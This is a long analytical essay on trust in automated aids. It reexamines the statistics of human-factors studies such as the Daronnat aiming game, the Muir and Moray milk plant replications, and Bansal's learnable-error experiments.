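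Players differed a good deal in how much they trusted the same agent, although Daronnat and colleagues describe the standard deviation of trust ratings as very low and take this as a sign that the agents affected players consistently. They may have read the figures printed beside the mean ratings, such as 7.82 ± 0.26, as standard deviations. These figures are standard errors, which measure uncertainty about the mean. If they were standard deviations, the 1.54-point gap between the reliable agents would be nearly six standard deviations. The reported gap is 0.86 standard deviations, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.8 points.

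Neither the company nor the university that funded the study has authorised the researchers to share the data, so outsiders cannot easily check these findings. The later experiments in the thesis don't answer the question either, because none includes a biased agent.

### Trust at the bottom of the scale

One could conclude from the trust ratings that predictability matters only when an agent is reliable. In the thesis, Daronnat accepts the hypothesis about trust only for the reliable agents. But the abstracts of both papers report that predictable agents have a more positive effect on trust, without mentioning this limit.

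But trust in the unreliable agents was so low that the experiment could hardly have detected an effect of predictability. Both agents averaged about 2.2, and the lowest possible rating was 1. Among the reliable agents, predictability raised trust from 5.28 points above the minimum to 6.82, an increase of 29%. If it raised the unreliable agents' points above the minimum by the same proportion, trust would have gone from 2.17 for the erratic agent to only about 2.5 for the predictable one. The standard error of each mean was about 0.16, so the experiment would usually have missed a difference that small.

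The players may also have had too little chance to notice the bias. They rated the biased unreliable agent no easier to predict than the unbiased one. Daronnat and colleagues acknowledge in the 2021 paper, but not in the 2020 version, that they set the low level of reliability too low for players to perceive how the agents' errors differed. They therefore base their conclusions mainly on the reliable agents.

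Comparison with other agents may also have lowered the ratings. Every player also worked with a flawless agent and two fairly good ones, and may have judged the poor agents against them. A player who had used only an agent with a 30% hit rate might have rated it a little higher, leaving more room for a difference to appear.

The zero effect on trust among unreliable agents is therefore weak evidence that predictability has no value in a poor agent. Predictability might still help if people could see it and the scale had room to record its effect.

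### Why did the reliable biased agent do better?

The strongest result is the advantage of the biased agent over the unbiased one when both were reliable. Players may have learned the direction of the biased agent's errors and corrected for them. As the aiming example showed, this could explain a gain of ten percentage points in recall only if the biased agent's errors were clearly less scattered than the unbiased agent's, and the papers conflict on whether they were.

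Daronnat and colleagues wrote in 2020 that they controlled the combination of bias and variance to produce each level of performance, which would have allowed them to give the biased agent less variance. But the 2021 paper describes a single fixed amount of variance for each level. If the 2021 description is right, correcting the bias could bring players up to the 0.72 they achieved with the unbiased agent, but not to 0.82.

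Judging by the override times, players probably let most of the biased agent's aims stand and corrected some of them, rather than correcting constantly. They spent 5.3 seconds per round steering with the biased agent, half as long as with the unbiased one. A round averaged about 52 missiles, so they steered for about a tenth of a second per missile. The crosshair can travel 80 pixels in that time, so a quick nudge for every missile was just possible, but it seems less likely.

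Other explanations are possible. Players may have recognized sooner which of the biased agent's aims needed help, leaving them more time for the difficult missiles. Or the biased agent may have been more accurate, since the researchers' check that the two agents were equally accurate could have missed a difference. Players rated the biased agent as more reliable, at 4.1 against 3.5, apparently on a seven-point scale. They may have done so because it aimed better, or because they judged each agent by how well they had done with it.

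## Do trust ratings, overriding and workload move together?

In the aiming game, the agents that players trusted most were also the ones they overrode least and found least demanding. Daronnat and colleagues concluded that an agent could infer a player's trust from behaviour, without stopping the game to ask. For example, an agent that detected needless overriding might try to regain the player's trust.

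They based this conclusion on two results. First, trust had a rank correlation of −0.80 with override time and −0.73 with workload. A rank correlation compares the order of two sets of scores, and runs from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (the same order). Second, a regression that predicted trust from a weighted sum of other measurements had an R² of 0.915, which would normally mean that it explained about 91% of the variation in trust. But both results exaggerate how much a person's behaviour reveals about their trust in a particular aid.

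### Correlations across five very different agents

The correlations pool 450 trust ratings from thirty players, who each used five agents for three rounds. Most players trusted the flawless agent and left it alone, and distrusted the two poor ones and kept overriding them. This alone produces a strong negative correlation between trust and override time. The correlation shows that players could tell good agents from bad ones, but not that, among players using the same agent, those who overrode it more also trusted it less.

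The published averages give a rough idea of how much differences between agents contribute to the pooled correlation. Across the five agents, average trust has a Pearson correlation of −0.98 with both average override time and average workload. If trust were unrelated to override time among players using the same agent, the pooled correlation would still be about −0.6, given how widely individual scores varied. The reported correlation is stronger, at −0.80, so trust and override time were probably also related among players using the same agent. It is hard to say how strongly, because the reported figure is a rank correlation and is not strictly comparable with this estimate.

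### What does an R² of 0.915 mean here?

Some of the regression results look impossible. Age alone has an R² of 0.686, although its correlation with trust is only 0.08. Override time has the strongest correlation with trust but the lowest R², at 0.082. The "mean square error" column ranges from about 1,800 to 17,000, but a prediction on a scale from 1 to 11 can have a squared error of at most 100.

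A missing intercept would explain the strange R² values. The intercept is a constant that a regression normally adds to every prediction. Without it, a regression on override time must predict zero trust for a player who never overrides the agent, when such players actually trust it most. Statistical software also tends to calculate R² differently when there is no intercept:

ordinary R² = 1 − (squared errors) / (squared distances of the ratings from their mean)

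R² without an intercept = 1 − (squared errors) / (squared ratings)

Daronnat and colleagues do not mention an intercept, but their figures allow a check, using calculations that are not in their paper. A missing intercept cannot explain the huge "mean square errors", so that column is probably mislabelled. Suppose each value is really the amount the model explains, divided by its number of predictors. Multiplying the value by the number of predictors and dividing by R² should then give the total amount to be explained, which should be the same for every model because they all predict the same ratings.

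| Predictors | Number of predictors | "Mean square error" | R² | Implied total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | 8 | 2,491.9 | 0.915 | 21,787 |
| Override time and three performance scores | 4 | 4,717.9 | 0.867 | 21,767 |
| Recall (share of missiles destroyed) | 1 | 17,253.2 | 0.793 | 21,757 |
| Age | 1 | 14,927.5 | 0.686 | 21,760 |
| Workload | 1 | 7,796.8 | 0.357 | 21,840 |
| Override time | 1 | 1,830.2 | 0.082 | 22,320 |

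The totals nearly match, except the one for override time. The published R² values include a small downward adjustment for the number of predictors, which matters most when R² is low. Without this adjustment, all twelve models in the paper give totals between about 21,730 and 21,780. As an independent check, the published means and standard errors of the trust ratings imply that the squares of all 450 ratings add up to about 21,740, if each mean covers 90 ratings. The models' R² was therefore almost certainly measured from zero.

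Measured this way, R² is high even for a useless model. The average rating was 5.81, and a model that predicted 5.81 for every player would have an R² of 0.70. Predicting from age does nearly as well because the players' ages vary little compared with their average. Multiplying age by 0.21 gives 5.7 for a 27-year-old, which is close to the average rating whether or not older players trust agents more.

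The ordinary R² of the best model follows from the same figures:

variation around the mean = 21,750 − 450 × 5.81² ≈ 6,560

variation left unexplained = 21,750 − 8 × 2,491.9 ≈ 1,815

ordinary R² = 1 − 1,815 / 6,560 ≈ 0.72

The model's 0.72 is still high, but knowing only which agent a player was using explains about 74% of the variation. Refitting the model with an intercept could raise the 0.72 a little, but its eight predictors may still indicate little more than which agent the player was using.

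Adding age and gender to the model raised the published R² from 0.894 to 0.915. Daronnat and colleagues took this as a sign that personal characteristics help predict trust, but age and gender may just have stood in for the missing constant. The R² also measures how well the model fits the ratings used to build it. A better test would be to predict the ratings of new players who all use the same agent.

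### Mistakes, lapses and slips

Two later experiments in Daronnat's thesis used the same game with agents that differed less, and the correlations were much weaker. In one, 24 players each used four agents. The baseline agent hit about 80% of missiles. The other three were copies of it that failed for 30 seconds in two of the four one-minute rounds, a quarter of the session. One made "mistakes", darting between targets without settling on any. Another had "lapses", when it stopped. The third made "slips", aiming so badly that it hit almost nothing.

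| Agent | Recall | Override time (seconds) | Trust | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.89 | 10.4 | 64 | 53 |
| Mistakes | 0.85 | 15.3 | 45 | 60 |
| Lapses | 0.87 | 13.2 | 44 | 55 |
| Slips | 0.86 | 13.4 | 47 | 56 |
| No agent | 0.79 | 24.9 | – | 61 |

Players trusted the three failing agents about equally, and each about 20 points less than the baseline, apparently on a scale up to 100. They spent the most time overriding the agent that made mistakes and also found it the most demanding, although the difference in workload was significant only against the baseline. In his discussion, Daronnat also describes workload as significantly higher with lapses than with the baseline, and at one point calls the agent that made slips the most taxing, but his results support neither statement.

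These comparisons do not cleanly isolate the type of error. The failing agents were less reliable than the baseline by design. Daronnat checked that the three failing agents performed alike, but again relied on non-significant differences in simulated play. He also did not measure whether players could predict one type of failure better than another. Three coders could readily identify lapses and mistakes from players' comments but found slips harder to tell apart. This suggests that players recognised some failures more easily after they happened, but not that they could predict them.

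Across these four agents, trust had a rank correlation of only −0.25 with override time and −0.32 with workload. The best single predictor of trust was recall, at 0.36. This does not contradict the first experiment, because correlations usually shrink when people rate things that are more alike. But a designer who wants to infer trust usually has one aid in service, or several similar ones, so the weaker correlations are more relevant.

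The lapses also show that override time can rise even when players are just as willing to rely on the agent. When the agent stopped, players had to steer or let the missiles fall. It was stopped for a quarter of the session. If players steered as much as they did alone during that time, and as much as they did with the baseline agent the rest of the time, their override time would be 0.25 × 24.9 + 0.75 × 10.4, or about 14 seconds. It was actually 13.2 seconds. Players may therefore have relied on the agent as much as ever while it worked, even though they rated it far less trustworthy.

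Findings about reliance also depend on which behaviour is measured. According to Daronnat, players corrected the agent with lapses less often than the baseline, but for longer in total. They made the most corrections to the agent with slips, but in short bursts. Players therefore relied on the agent with lapses more than on the baseline if reliance is measured by how few corrections they made, but less if it is measured by how little time they spent in control.

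### The same agent with part of the screen hidden

In the other experiment, 96 people played online with a single agent, and Daronnat hid parts of the screen for half of a round. Any changes in trust or overriding therefore came from what the players could see, not from the agent's skill. Higher trust tended to accompany less override time (rank correlation −0.31) and was almost unrelated to recall (−0.08).

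Players trusted the agent most when darkness covered everything except a small area around the crosshair. They rated their trust at 4.11 out of 7, compared with 3.49 when they could see everything, although they destroyed slightly fewer missiles in the dark (72% against 77%). They may have trusted the agent more because they had less information to help them catch its errors, or because they needed it more.

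Hiding the top or bottom half of the screen affected overriding but not trust. Players steered for significantly longer with the top hidden (25.1 seconds) than with the bottom hidden (22.3 seconds). Trust was, if anything, slightly higher with the top hidden, at 3.90 against 3.64. Daronnat suggests that players' feelings about the agent may have conflicted with their behaviour, but a simpler explanation may be that taking over was more useful with the top hidden. Players could then still see missiles nearing the cities and aim at them, whereas with the bottom hidden, the missiles disappeared just when they became urgent.

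Workload correlated only weakly with trust (−0.10), but the workload scores look faulty. The overall scores match the average of five ratings, with mental demand left out. They also include players' ratings of their own success without reversing them, so feeling more successful raises the workload score.

### Can reliability change trust without changing workload?

In the main aiming experiment, reliable agents raised trust and reduced workload. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) reports a less consistent pattern. In that study, 193 people chose between two uninhabited vehicles for each of 120 missions. An automated adviser recommended one vehicle, and participants decided whether to accept the recommendation and whether the information behind it was accurate. The adviser was reliable on 90%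 of missions for about half the participants and on 65% for the rest.

The researchers also varied the adviser's transparency, or how much of its reasoning it displayed. All participants saw its scores for each vehicle. The high-transparency groups also saw which hazards it had included and how much each one changed the score. Transparency differs from predictability because it helps people catch an error in the current case without necessarily helping them foresee the next one.

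Participants rated their trust in the more reliable adviser at 3.14 out of 5, against 2.30 for the less reliable one (F = 65.5), and made correct decisions about three seconds faster with it. But reliability had no significant effect on rated workload (p = 0.10). Transparency reduced workload from 57.6 to 53.0 out of 100 and sped up correct decisions by 4.5 seconds, but had no significant effect on trust.

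The evidence that transparency and reliability have different effects is stronger for trust than for workload. The published statistics imply that transparency changed average trust by at most about 0.3 points in either direction, while reliability changed it by 0.84. For workload, the two effects may be similar in size. The F value for reliability implies a difference of about 3.5 points (95% confidence interval roughly −0.6 to 7.7), compared with 4.6 points for transparency. The reliability effect just missed significance and the transparency effect just reached it, which is not good evidence that only transparency affects workload.

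Gegoff and colleagues told one group that the adviser was "only reasonably reliable" and the other that it was highly reliable but not perfect. Some of the difference in trust may therefore come from these instructions rather than from what participants saw the adviser do.

The study also found that trust and the use of advice did not always move together. When the adviser showed less of its reasoning, participants with the less reliable version were less likely to both accept correct advice and judge its information correctly. When it showed more, this difference was no longer significant, but participants still trusted the less reliable adviser much less. They could check each recommendation, so they didn't need to trust the adviser in general to use its good advice.

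These results also make decision time harder to interpret as a measure of trust. Kohn and colleagues note that researchers often take a quick decision to follow advice as a sign of trust. But transparency sped up decisions without raising trust, presumably because it made the advice easier to check.

The aiming game may have shown a clearer effect of reliability on workload because players had to steer to make up for poor aim, and the gap between a 70% and a 30% hit rate was large. Participants using the adviser had to check the information on every mission, however reliable the adviser was. The aiming players also rated every agent, so they could compare them directly, while each participant in Gegoff and colleagues' study used only one version of the adviser. Gegoff and colleagues acknowledge that other studies have commonly found lower workload with more reliable automation, and their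 result does not overturn that finding.

### What does override time measure?

Two players could each steer for ten seconds in a round of the aiming game for different reasons. One might distrust the agent and want to correct every shot, but manage only ten seconds because missiles arrive so fast. The other might trust the agent but take over whenever the screen is quiet because he enjoys aiming. A program that inferred trust from override time would overestimate the first player's trust and underestimate the second's.

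Other influences work similarly. Kohn and colleagues report evidence that people tend to prefer manual control but dislike switching back and forth. A player who is already steering may therefore keep steering after the agent has recovered, while a player with mild doubts may never take over. People also rely more on themselves when they think the risk is high, so raising the stakes could increase overriding without reducing trust.

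Workload is especially hard to separate from overriding because each affects the other. Steering takes effort, so overriding raises workload, but a heavy workload can also keep a player from overriding. An experimenter could separate these effects by keeping the agent the same and adding an unrelated task, such as responding to sounds. If overriding fell while trust ratings stayed the same, players would be overriding less because they were busier, not because they trusted the agent more.

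Ratings also have weaknesses, because asking for them during the task interrupts it and asking afterwards relies on memory. A single rating per round, as in the main aiming experiment, cannot show whether trust fell after a particular miss and then recovered. Kohn and colleagues describe a quicker method in which people report only whether their trust has risen, fallen or stayed the same. It can be used often but may be less reliable than a longer questionnaire. They recommend combining behavioural measures with ratings.

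Physical signals avoid some of these problems, but they also change with workload. Researchers have used heart rate and skin conductance, which increases with sweating, as signs of trust because people should be calmer with a partner they trust. But if a player's heart rate rises when an agent starts missing, the cause could be falling trust, extra steering or both. Kohn and colleagues advise against using either signal as a main measure of trust until researchers have validated them further.

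They are more positive about eye tracking, because people tend to look more often at automation they distrust. Eye tracking works best when the automation has its own part of the display, such as a panel an operator can check or ignore. It would be less useful in the aiming game, where players have to watch the crosshair to know when to fire, whether or not they trust the agent moving it.

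## Does trust rest on predictability?

Players in the aiming game rated their trust in each agent on a single scale, which measured how much they trusted it but not what that trust rested on. In the best-known theory of how trust in machines develops, trust starts with predictability. Muir, a human-factors researcher, adapted the theory from research on couples by the psychologists Rempel, Holmes and Zanna.

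Rempel and colleagues argued that people first trust a partner because the partner behaves consistently. People then come to see the partner as dependable, so they trust the partner's character and not just particular acts. Eventually they have faith in the partner even in situations the couple has never faced.

In 1994 Muir proposed that trust in an unfamiliar machine rests first on predictability, then on dependability, and finally on faith. A machine is predictable if it acts consistently in a given situation, and dependable if the operator can count on it as a whole. Faith is the operator's expectation that the machine will also cope with conditions they have not yet seen it handle.

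### The milk plant

Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, tested the theory with a simulated plant that pasteurises milk. Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, reprogrammed the plant to repeat the experiment. (This is Jieun Lee, not the Lee of Lee and See.)

In the reprogrammed version, raw milk collects in a main vat, and a pump sends it through a heater to a valve. Milk between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius goes to the output vat. Cooler milk returns to the main vat, and hotter milk goes to waste. Operators try to pasteurise as much milk as possible without emptying the main vat, which would shut down the plant. They control the heater by hand, but can set the pump's rate themselves or leave it to an automatic controller.

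The pump's flow of milk and the rate on its display can each be accurate, wrong by a constant amount or wrong by a varying amount, which gives nine combinations. In Lee's version, a constant error made the value 10% too high. When the pump's error varied, its flow scattered around the requested rate with a standard deviation of 2% of that rate.

### Faith first, or dependability?

Muir and Moray asked operators to rate the pump's predictability and dependability, their faith in it and their overall trust. Faith best predicted overall trust at first, then dependability and finally predictability, the reverse of the order Muir had expected. Lee and See suggest that this happened because operators had read what the automation was for before they had seen much of its performance.

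Later experiments did not reproduce this order. Lee recruited twelve male students in Japan, a larger group than in the original, but analysed data from only nine because the other three let the vat run dry. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists the published version of this study, *Revisiting human-machine trust* by Lee and colleagues (2021), as a failed replication of *Trust in automation. Part II*.

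*Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?* (Long, Lee and colleagues, 2020) reports two more experiments, the second with engineering students, as in the original. Lee's thesis also describes an experiment with twelve engineering students, ten of whom Lee included in the analysis. The thesis takes some of its statistics from the paper, so the two accounts probably describe the same students.

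The table below shows how much of the variation in trust each rating explained (R²) in the thesis's two experiments. One value is slightly below zero, which is possible for an adjusted R².

| Participants | Point in the experiment | Predictability | Dependability | Faith |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine male students | First use of automatic pump | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| | First training session | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
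| | Last training session | 0.42 | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| | Main experiment, no errors | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Ten engineering students | First use of automatic pump | 0.31 | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| | First training session | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.22 |
| | Last training session | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.72 |
| | Main experiment, no errors | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.13 |

Dependability was the best early predictor of trust in both groups, and in both of Long and colleagues' experiments. This supports neither Muir's theory nor the original result. The later stages are less clear. Dependability remained the best predictor throughout for the male students, but faith briefly overtook it for the engineering students. Long and colleagues describe trust as progressing later to predictability and faith.

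In samples this small, the ratings can easily come out in the wrong order. If ten people's ratings have a correlation of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.86. After the male students' first training session, their ratings of predictability and dependability were also so similar that the analysis could not reliably separate them. At that point, predictability and faith together had an R² of 0.84, not far below the 0.92 for dependability.

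The wording of the questions may also have favoured dependability. Operators rated it by answering "To what extent can you count on the pump to do its job?" and overall trust by answering "To what extent do you trust the pump?" These questions mean nearly the same thing, so the answers should agree whatever trust is based on. For predictability, operators rated how well they could predict the pump from moment to moment, which is more clearly distinct from trust.

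### A predictor of trust, or a cause?

The analysis of the ratings tests whether people who find a machine predictable also trust it more. It can't show whether making a machine more predictable raises trust, because it compares operators who have used the same machine. In the last row for each group, that machine made no errors.

Suppose ten operators all rate a pump's predictability at 90 out of 100, but their trust ratings range from 60 to 95. Predictability cannot explain these differences in trust, because all ten rated it the same. Yet if the pump became erratic, all ten might trust it much less. Conversely, some people may like machines and give a pump high marks on every question. Ratings of predictability and trust would then rise together, even if making the pump more predictable had no effect on trust.

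For the same reason, a rating can predict trust better or worse over time even if what trust depends on stays the same. Operators may disagree about how predictable a new pump is, then agree after a few hours of use. Their predictability ratings would then predict trust less well, even if predictability mattered to each of them as much as before.

### What the pump's errors did to trust

The pump's errors are better evidence on whether predictability affects trust, because the researchers changed the machine itself. Muir and Moray report that any sign of incompetence reduced trust, even if it did not affect the plant's overall performance. Operators used automation they trusted and preferred to do the task by hand when they distrusted it. According to Lee, trust in the original experiment tended to grow with experience when the pump was accurate or had a constant error, but not when its error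 varied.

Lee and See, citing this experiment and a later one, write that a small fault with unpredictable results reduced trust more than a large constant fault. If so, error size cannot explain the difference, which suggests that predictability itself affects trust. But the effect need not be large. In *Understanding Is Key*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) review earlier research and note that small errors can greatly reduce trust, while operators become less and less sensitive to larger ones. A large constant error might therefore reduce trust only slightly more than a small one, and a modest effect of unpredictability could outweigh that difference.

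Lee's two experiments give mixed support. The table below shows average trust out of 100, calculated from the results for the nine versions of the plant.

| Location of error | Participants | No error | Constant error | Variable error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pump | Nine male students | 80.3 | 76.3 | 80.3 |
| Pump | Ten engineering students | 81.4 | 75.7 | 81.3 |
| Display | Nine male students | 83.0 | 79.0 | 74.9 |
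| Display | Ten engineering students | 83.6 | 80.0 | 74.7 |

When the pump erred, both groups trusted it less if the error was constant than if it varied. This is weak evidence against the idea that trust rests on predictability, because the constant error had a mean squared error 25 times as large as the variable one (10² against 2²). The effect of pump errors on overall trust was also not significant in either experiment.

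The constant error was also more harmful in this plant because its effects add up. Over the 80 steps of a run, a pump that always moves 10% too much would move an extra eight steps' worth of milk if nobody corrected it. If the variable error changed at random at each step, its effects would mostly cancel out, leaving a typical surplus or shortage of about 0.18 steps' worth (2% × √80).

Operators may have trusted the pump less when its error was constant because they scored lower with it. The male students averaged 90.8 with the constant error and 95.1 with the variable one, and the engineering students averaged 83.6 and 89.2.

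An operator who knew about the constant error could correct it completely by switching to manual control and requesting a rate about 9% lower, but many probably didn't know about it. In interviews, nine of the twelve male students said they had noticed errors, but they couldn't tell pump errors from display errors. Lee set the normal flow to 20 litres per second, while a picture of the original plant shows 80. A 10% error was therefore only 2 litres per second instead of 8, which may have made it harder to notice.

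The results for display errors fit Muir's emphasis on predictability better. Both groups trusted the pump least when the display erred variably, and the overall effect of display errors was significant in each experiment (p = 0.04). For the male students, the reported p-value for the difference between an accurate display and one that erred variably is also 0.04. Lee states that this value is corrected for multiple comparisons, but the reported t value of 2.40 gives about 0.04 without correction, and correcting for three comparisons would raise it to about 0.13. The text about the engineering students also gives higher averages (88.3 for the accurate display and 84.2 for the variable one) than the thesis's table of results, which this comparison uses.

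This does not settle whether unpredictability caused the loss of trust, because the display's variable error may have been larger or more noticeable than the pump's. If both errors were equally large and changed equally often, an erratic pump with an accurate display should look much like an accurate pump with an erratic display. But the male students rated their trust at 84.9 with the erratic pump and only 74.7 with the erratic display. Lee does not give the size of the display's variable error. It may have been larger than 2%, or it may have changed at every step, while the pump's error changed only with each new target.

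Errors in the display also affected trust in the pump's control. Engineering students rated their trust in the control at 80.8 when the display was accurate but at 69.0 when it was erratic, although the display did not change how the pump worked. Muir and Moray found that distrust in one function spread to another function of the same component, but not to an independent component. An operator who has only an unreliable reading has good reason to doubt the pump, because a real fault would be harder to see.

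The errors had little effect on how much operators used the automatic pump. The male students used it 60% to 68% of the time in all nine versions of the plant. Three never used it and three always did, so many of the students had apparently settled on a way of working before the errors appeared. In the original experiment, operators used it only 12% of the time. The engineering students used it 27% of the time, and their use was almost unrelated to their trust (r = 0.09).

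### A robot that leaves its path

A machine can surprise people without making an error. Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2024) studied this in *The Journey or the Destination*, in which 82 people each worked with a robot on a virtual military mission. Participants first learned the robot's planned path to its goal, but the robot left that path during the mission. For some participants the outcome was better than the plan would have given, and for others it was worse. In each group, the robot explained its deviation to only some participants.

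Trust fell when the robot did not explain why it had left the path, but remained stable when it did. The outcome affected trust similarly with and without an explanation. Surprise can therefore reduce trust, but this result does not show whether it does so even when things turn out well, because the fall is for all participants who received no explanation, including those with a bad outcome. Answering that question would require separate results for participants who had a good outcome and no explanation.

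The experiment found no increase in workload from explanations, but it could have missed a moderate one. With about 41 people in each group, a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations. The evidence that outcome had a similar effect with and without an explanation is weaker, because a difference between the two effects would have to be about twice as large to have the same chance of being detected.

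The explanations may have helped because they made the robot's behaviour less puzzling, or because they showed that there was a good reason for the change. They did not necessarily help participants predict what the robot would do next. Kox and colleagues cite a study of automated driving in which explanations strengthened trust when they came before an event rather than after it. An advance explanation makes the event easier to predict, so that study comes closer to testing predictability.

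This differs from the result for the automated adviser for uninhabited vehicles, where showing more of the adviser's reasoning did not significantly change trust. The adviser's users expected a recommendation and received one on every mission. The robot's partners needed an explanation more, because they saw the robot abandon a plan they had just learned.

### Railway signallers

Balfe and colleagues studied trust in automation among experienced railway signallers at work in four British signalling centres. The signallers used Automated Route Setting, which sets routes for trains from the timetable and decides which trains to prioritise when some run late. The system does not show which route it will set next, so signallers rely on experience to judge when to step in, either by setting a route before it does or by disabling it on one section of track. They rarely turn it off completely.

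The researchers observed signallers for 90 minutes and recorded whether they were monitoring, intervening, planning, communicating or doing something unrelated to signalling. Signallers worked very differently from one another even when workstation conditions were similar. The researchers compared this behaviour with questionnaire ratings of nine possible influences on trust, including reliability, competence, predictability and understanding. Some ratings differed between signallers who intervened more and those who intervened less.

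Understanding was the strongest of the nine, whereas laboratory studies had usually found reliability and competence most important. The railway study's questionnaire separated understanding, which meant knowing what the system was doing, why and how, from predictability, which meant being able to predict its actions. Lee nevertheless cites the study as evidence that predictability is important. The two probably support each other, since a signaller who knows how the system ranks late trains can often work out which one it will send first.

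Competence may still matter as much to signallers as it does to people in laboratory studies. Balfe and colleagues point out that safety-critical systems tend to be highly reliable and competent. If most signallers agree that the system is competent, its competence cannot explain why some trust it more than others, just as predictability could not in the example of the ten pump operators. Their understanding of the system may vary more and so predict trust better.

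The study also cannot show that better understanding increases trust. A signaller who trusts the system and leaves it running has more chances to see how it handles late trains, so trust may also improve understanding.

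## Can people learn where an aid goes wrong, and does it help?

Railway signallers rely on experience to judge when their automation needs help. Bansal and colleagues studied this kind of learning in a factory game where an AI judges whether objects are defective. People could learn a simple, clear-cut rule for the AI's errors by trial and error, and they earned more when the rule was easier to learn. In later experiments, researchers told people where an aid fails. This helped in some tasks, but knowing that an aid is wrong is of little use to people who cannot work out the right answer.

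### Learning one object at a time

In each round, the worker either accepted Marvin's verdict, which earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 if it was wrong, or pressed a button to get the right answer, which earned nothing. The worker then saw the result. Bansal and colleagues randomly generated the rule for which objects were defective, so workers couldn't use their own expertise and could only do well by learning which objects Marvin got wrong.

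The researchers hired 25 workers for each condition through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They describe how one worker learned that Marvin erred on every small circle. After losing money on a small red circle, she began to override Marvin on small red circles, and then on red circles in general. She made several mistakes on small blue circles before she learned to override Marvin on those too. After one more mistake, on a small red circle, she overrode Marvin on all small circles and nothing else. Most of her mistakes came before round 45 of 100.

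While learning, such a worker may hold a rule that is too broad or too narrow, and a rule that is too narrow can lose more money. Suppose 100 objects include 20 small circles, half of them red, and 20 small squares. A worker who knows the true rule earns $3.20. One who overrides Marvin on everything small gives up 4 cents on each small square and earns $2.40. One who overrides only on small red circles accepts ten wrong verdicts and earns $1.60. With these payoffs, a worker who is unsure of the rule should err toward overriding.

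### Simple rules

Workers earned less over the last 50 rounds when the rule for Marvin's errors combined two descriptions ("red and square, or small and circle") than when it used one ("red and square").

Participants also tended to earn less as the number of visible features on the objects increased from two to seven. A likely reason is that there were more possible rules to consider. If each feature has two possible values, the number of rules of the "red and square" type rises from 4 with two features to 84 with seven.

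One result does not fit the advice to keep rules short. When the rule had a single description, workers earned more if it mentioned more features. Bansal and colleagues attribute this to the errors becoming more specific.

A simpler explanation may be that Marvin made fewer errors. If all combinations of features were equally common, "red and square" would cover a quarter of the objects, and a description with four features would cover only a sixteenth. The rule with two descriptions would cover half, so even a worker who knew it perfectly could earn only $1.00 in 50 rounds, compared with $1.50 for "red and square". Bansal and colleagues conclude that systems with the same accuracy can lead to different team performance, which implies that they adjusted the mix of objects to keep Marvin's accuracy fixed. But they do not list its accuracy in each condition, so readers cannot check how much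 of the effect comes from learning.

### Sharp and blurred rules

Bansal and colleagues also varied how loosely the aid's errors followed the rule (its stochasticity), using the four combinations of error rates below. The last column, which is not from their paper, shows the most a worker could expect to earn from knowing the rule if 20 of 100 objects fit it.

| Errors on objects that fit the rule | Errors on other objects | Expected earnings from knowing the rule |
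|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | $3.20 |
| 85% | 0% | $3.20 |
| 70% | 0% | $3.20 |
| 85% | 15% | $0.80 |

Accepting a verdict pays on average only if Marvin is right more than 80% of the time, because four gains of 4 cents cancel one loss of 16. Workers should therefore override Marvin on every object that fits the rule, even if Marvin gets 30% of them right. Occasional correct verdicts on these objects make the rule harder to discover but no less valuable. In the three conditions where Marvin erred only on objects that fit the rule, the share of workers choosing the best action rose over time and reached 100%, although more random errors made the rule harder to learn.

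When Marvin also erred on 15% of the other objects, the share stayed close to 50%. Bansal and colleagues take this as a sign that such boundaries are hard to learn. But the rule was also worth much less, because accepting a verdict on one of the other objects earned only 1 cent on average, with a standard deviation of about 7 cents. After 50 such objects, a worker's average would still be uncertain by about 1 cent, so a careful worker could reasonably doubt whether accepting Marvin's verdicts paid.

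The researchers may also have overstated how well people learn. They dropped the quarter of workers with the lowest scores, to remove people who were not taking the task seriously. This probably also removed some workers who tried but never found the rule. The researchers present the comparisons only as charts, without significance tests.

### Can a less accurate aid earn more?

Suppose a factory can choose between two versions of Marvin. One is 80% accurate and errs on exactly the 20 small circles in every 100 objects. The other is 90% accurate, but its 10 errors are scattered at random. A worker who knows the rule for the less accurate version again earns $3.20. With the more accurate version, the best policy is to accept everything, which earns 90 × 4 − 10 × 16 cents, or $2.00. To match the sharp version, the scattered one would need an accuracy a such that the average earnings per object,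 in cents, are equal:

4a − 16(1 − a) = 3.2

This gives a = 0.96, so in this example predictable errors are worth 16 percentage points of accuracy.

The advantage depends heavily on the cost of a wrong verdict. If accepting one cost 4 cents instead of 16, the worker would earn $3.20 with either version, and if it cost less, the more accurate version would be better. The worker must also learn the rule, and each small circle accepted while learning it costs 16 cents. Eight such mistakes would use up the $1.20 advantage over the first 100 objects, although they would hardly matter over several thousand. The example also assumes that the worker can always get the right answer by pressing a button.

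Bansal and colleagues advise developers to consider giving up a little accuracy for errors that are easier to learn. Bansal's doctoral thesis, *Three Maxims for Developing Human-Centered AI for Decision Making* (2021), includes these experiments. It also argues formally that, in a simple setting, an AI trained with the user's expectations in mind can make a better team with the user than the most accurate AI.

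The experiments may also directly test whether people do better when an aid's errors are easier to learn. According to the thesis, teams earned less as Marvin's errors became more random, and much less when errors fell on both sides of the boundary. Marvin's accuracy in these conditions again depends on how the researchers chose the objects. If the mix stayed the same, Marvin was slightly more accurate when it erred on 85% or 70% of the objects that fitted the rule than when it erred on all of them. Workers would then have done worse with a more accurate aid because its errors were harder to learn.

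### When an update moves the errors

A user who has learned an aid's errors can do worse after switching to a more accurate version. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) studied this with the same game. According to the thesis's summary, teams did better after updates that kept the old version's successes and worse after updates that introduced new errors, even though those updates also made the AI more accurate.

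The researchers call an update compatible if it still gets right what the old version got right. Their score is a simple fraction:

compatibility = (cases both versions get right) / (cases the old version gets right)

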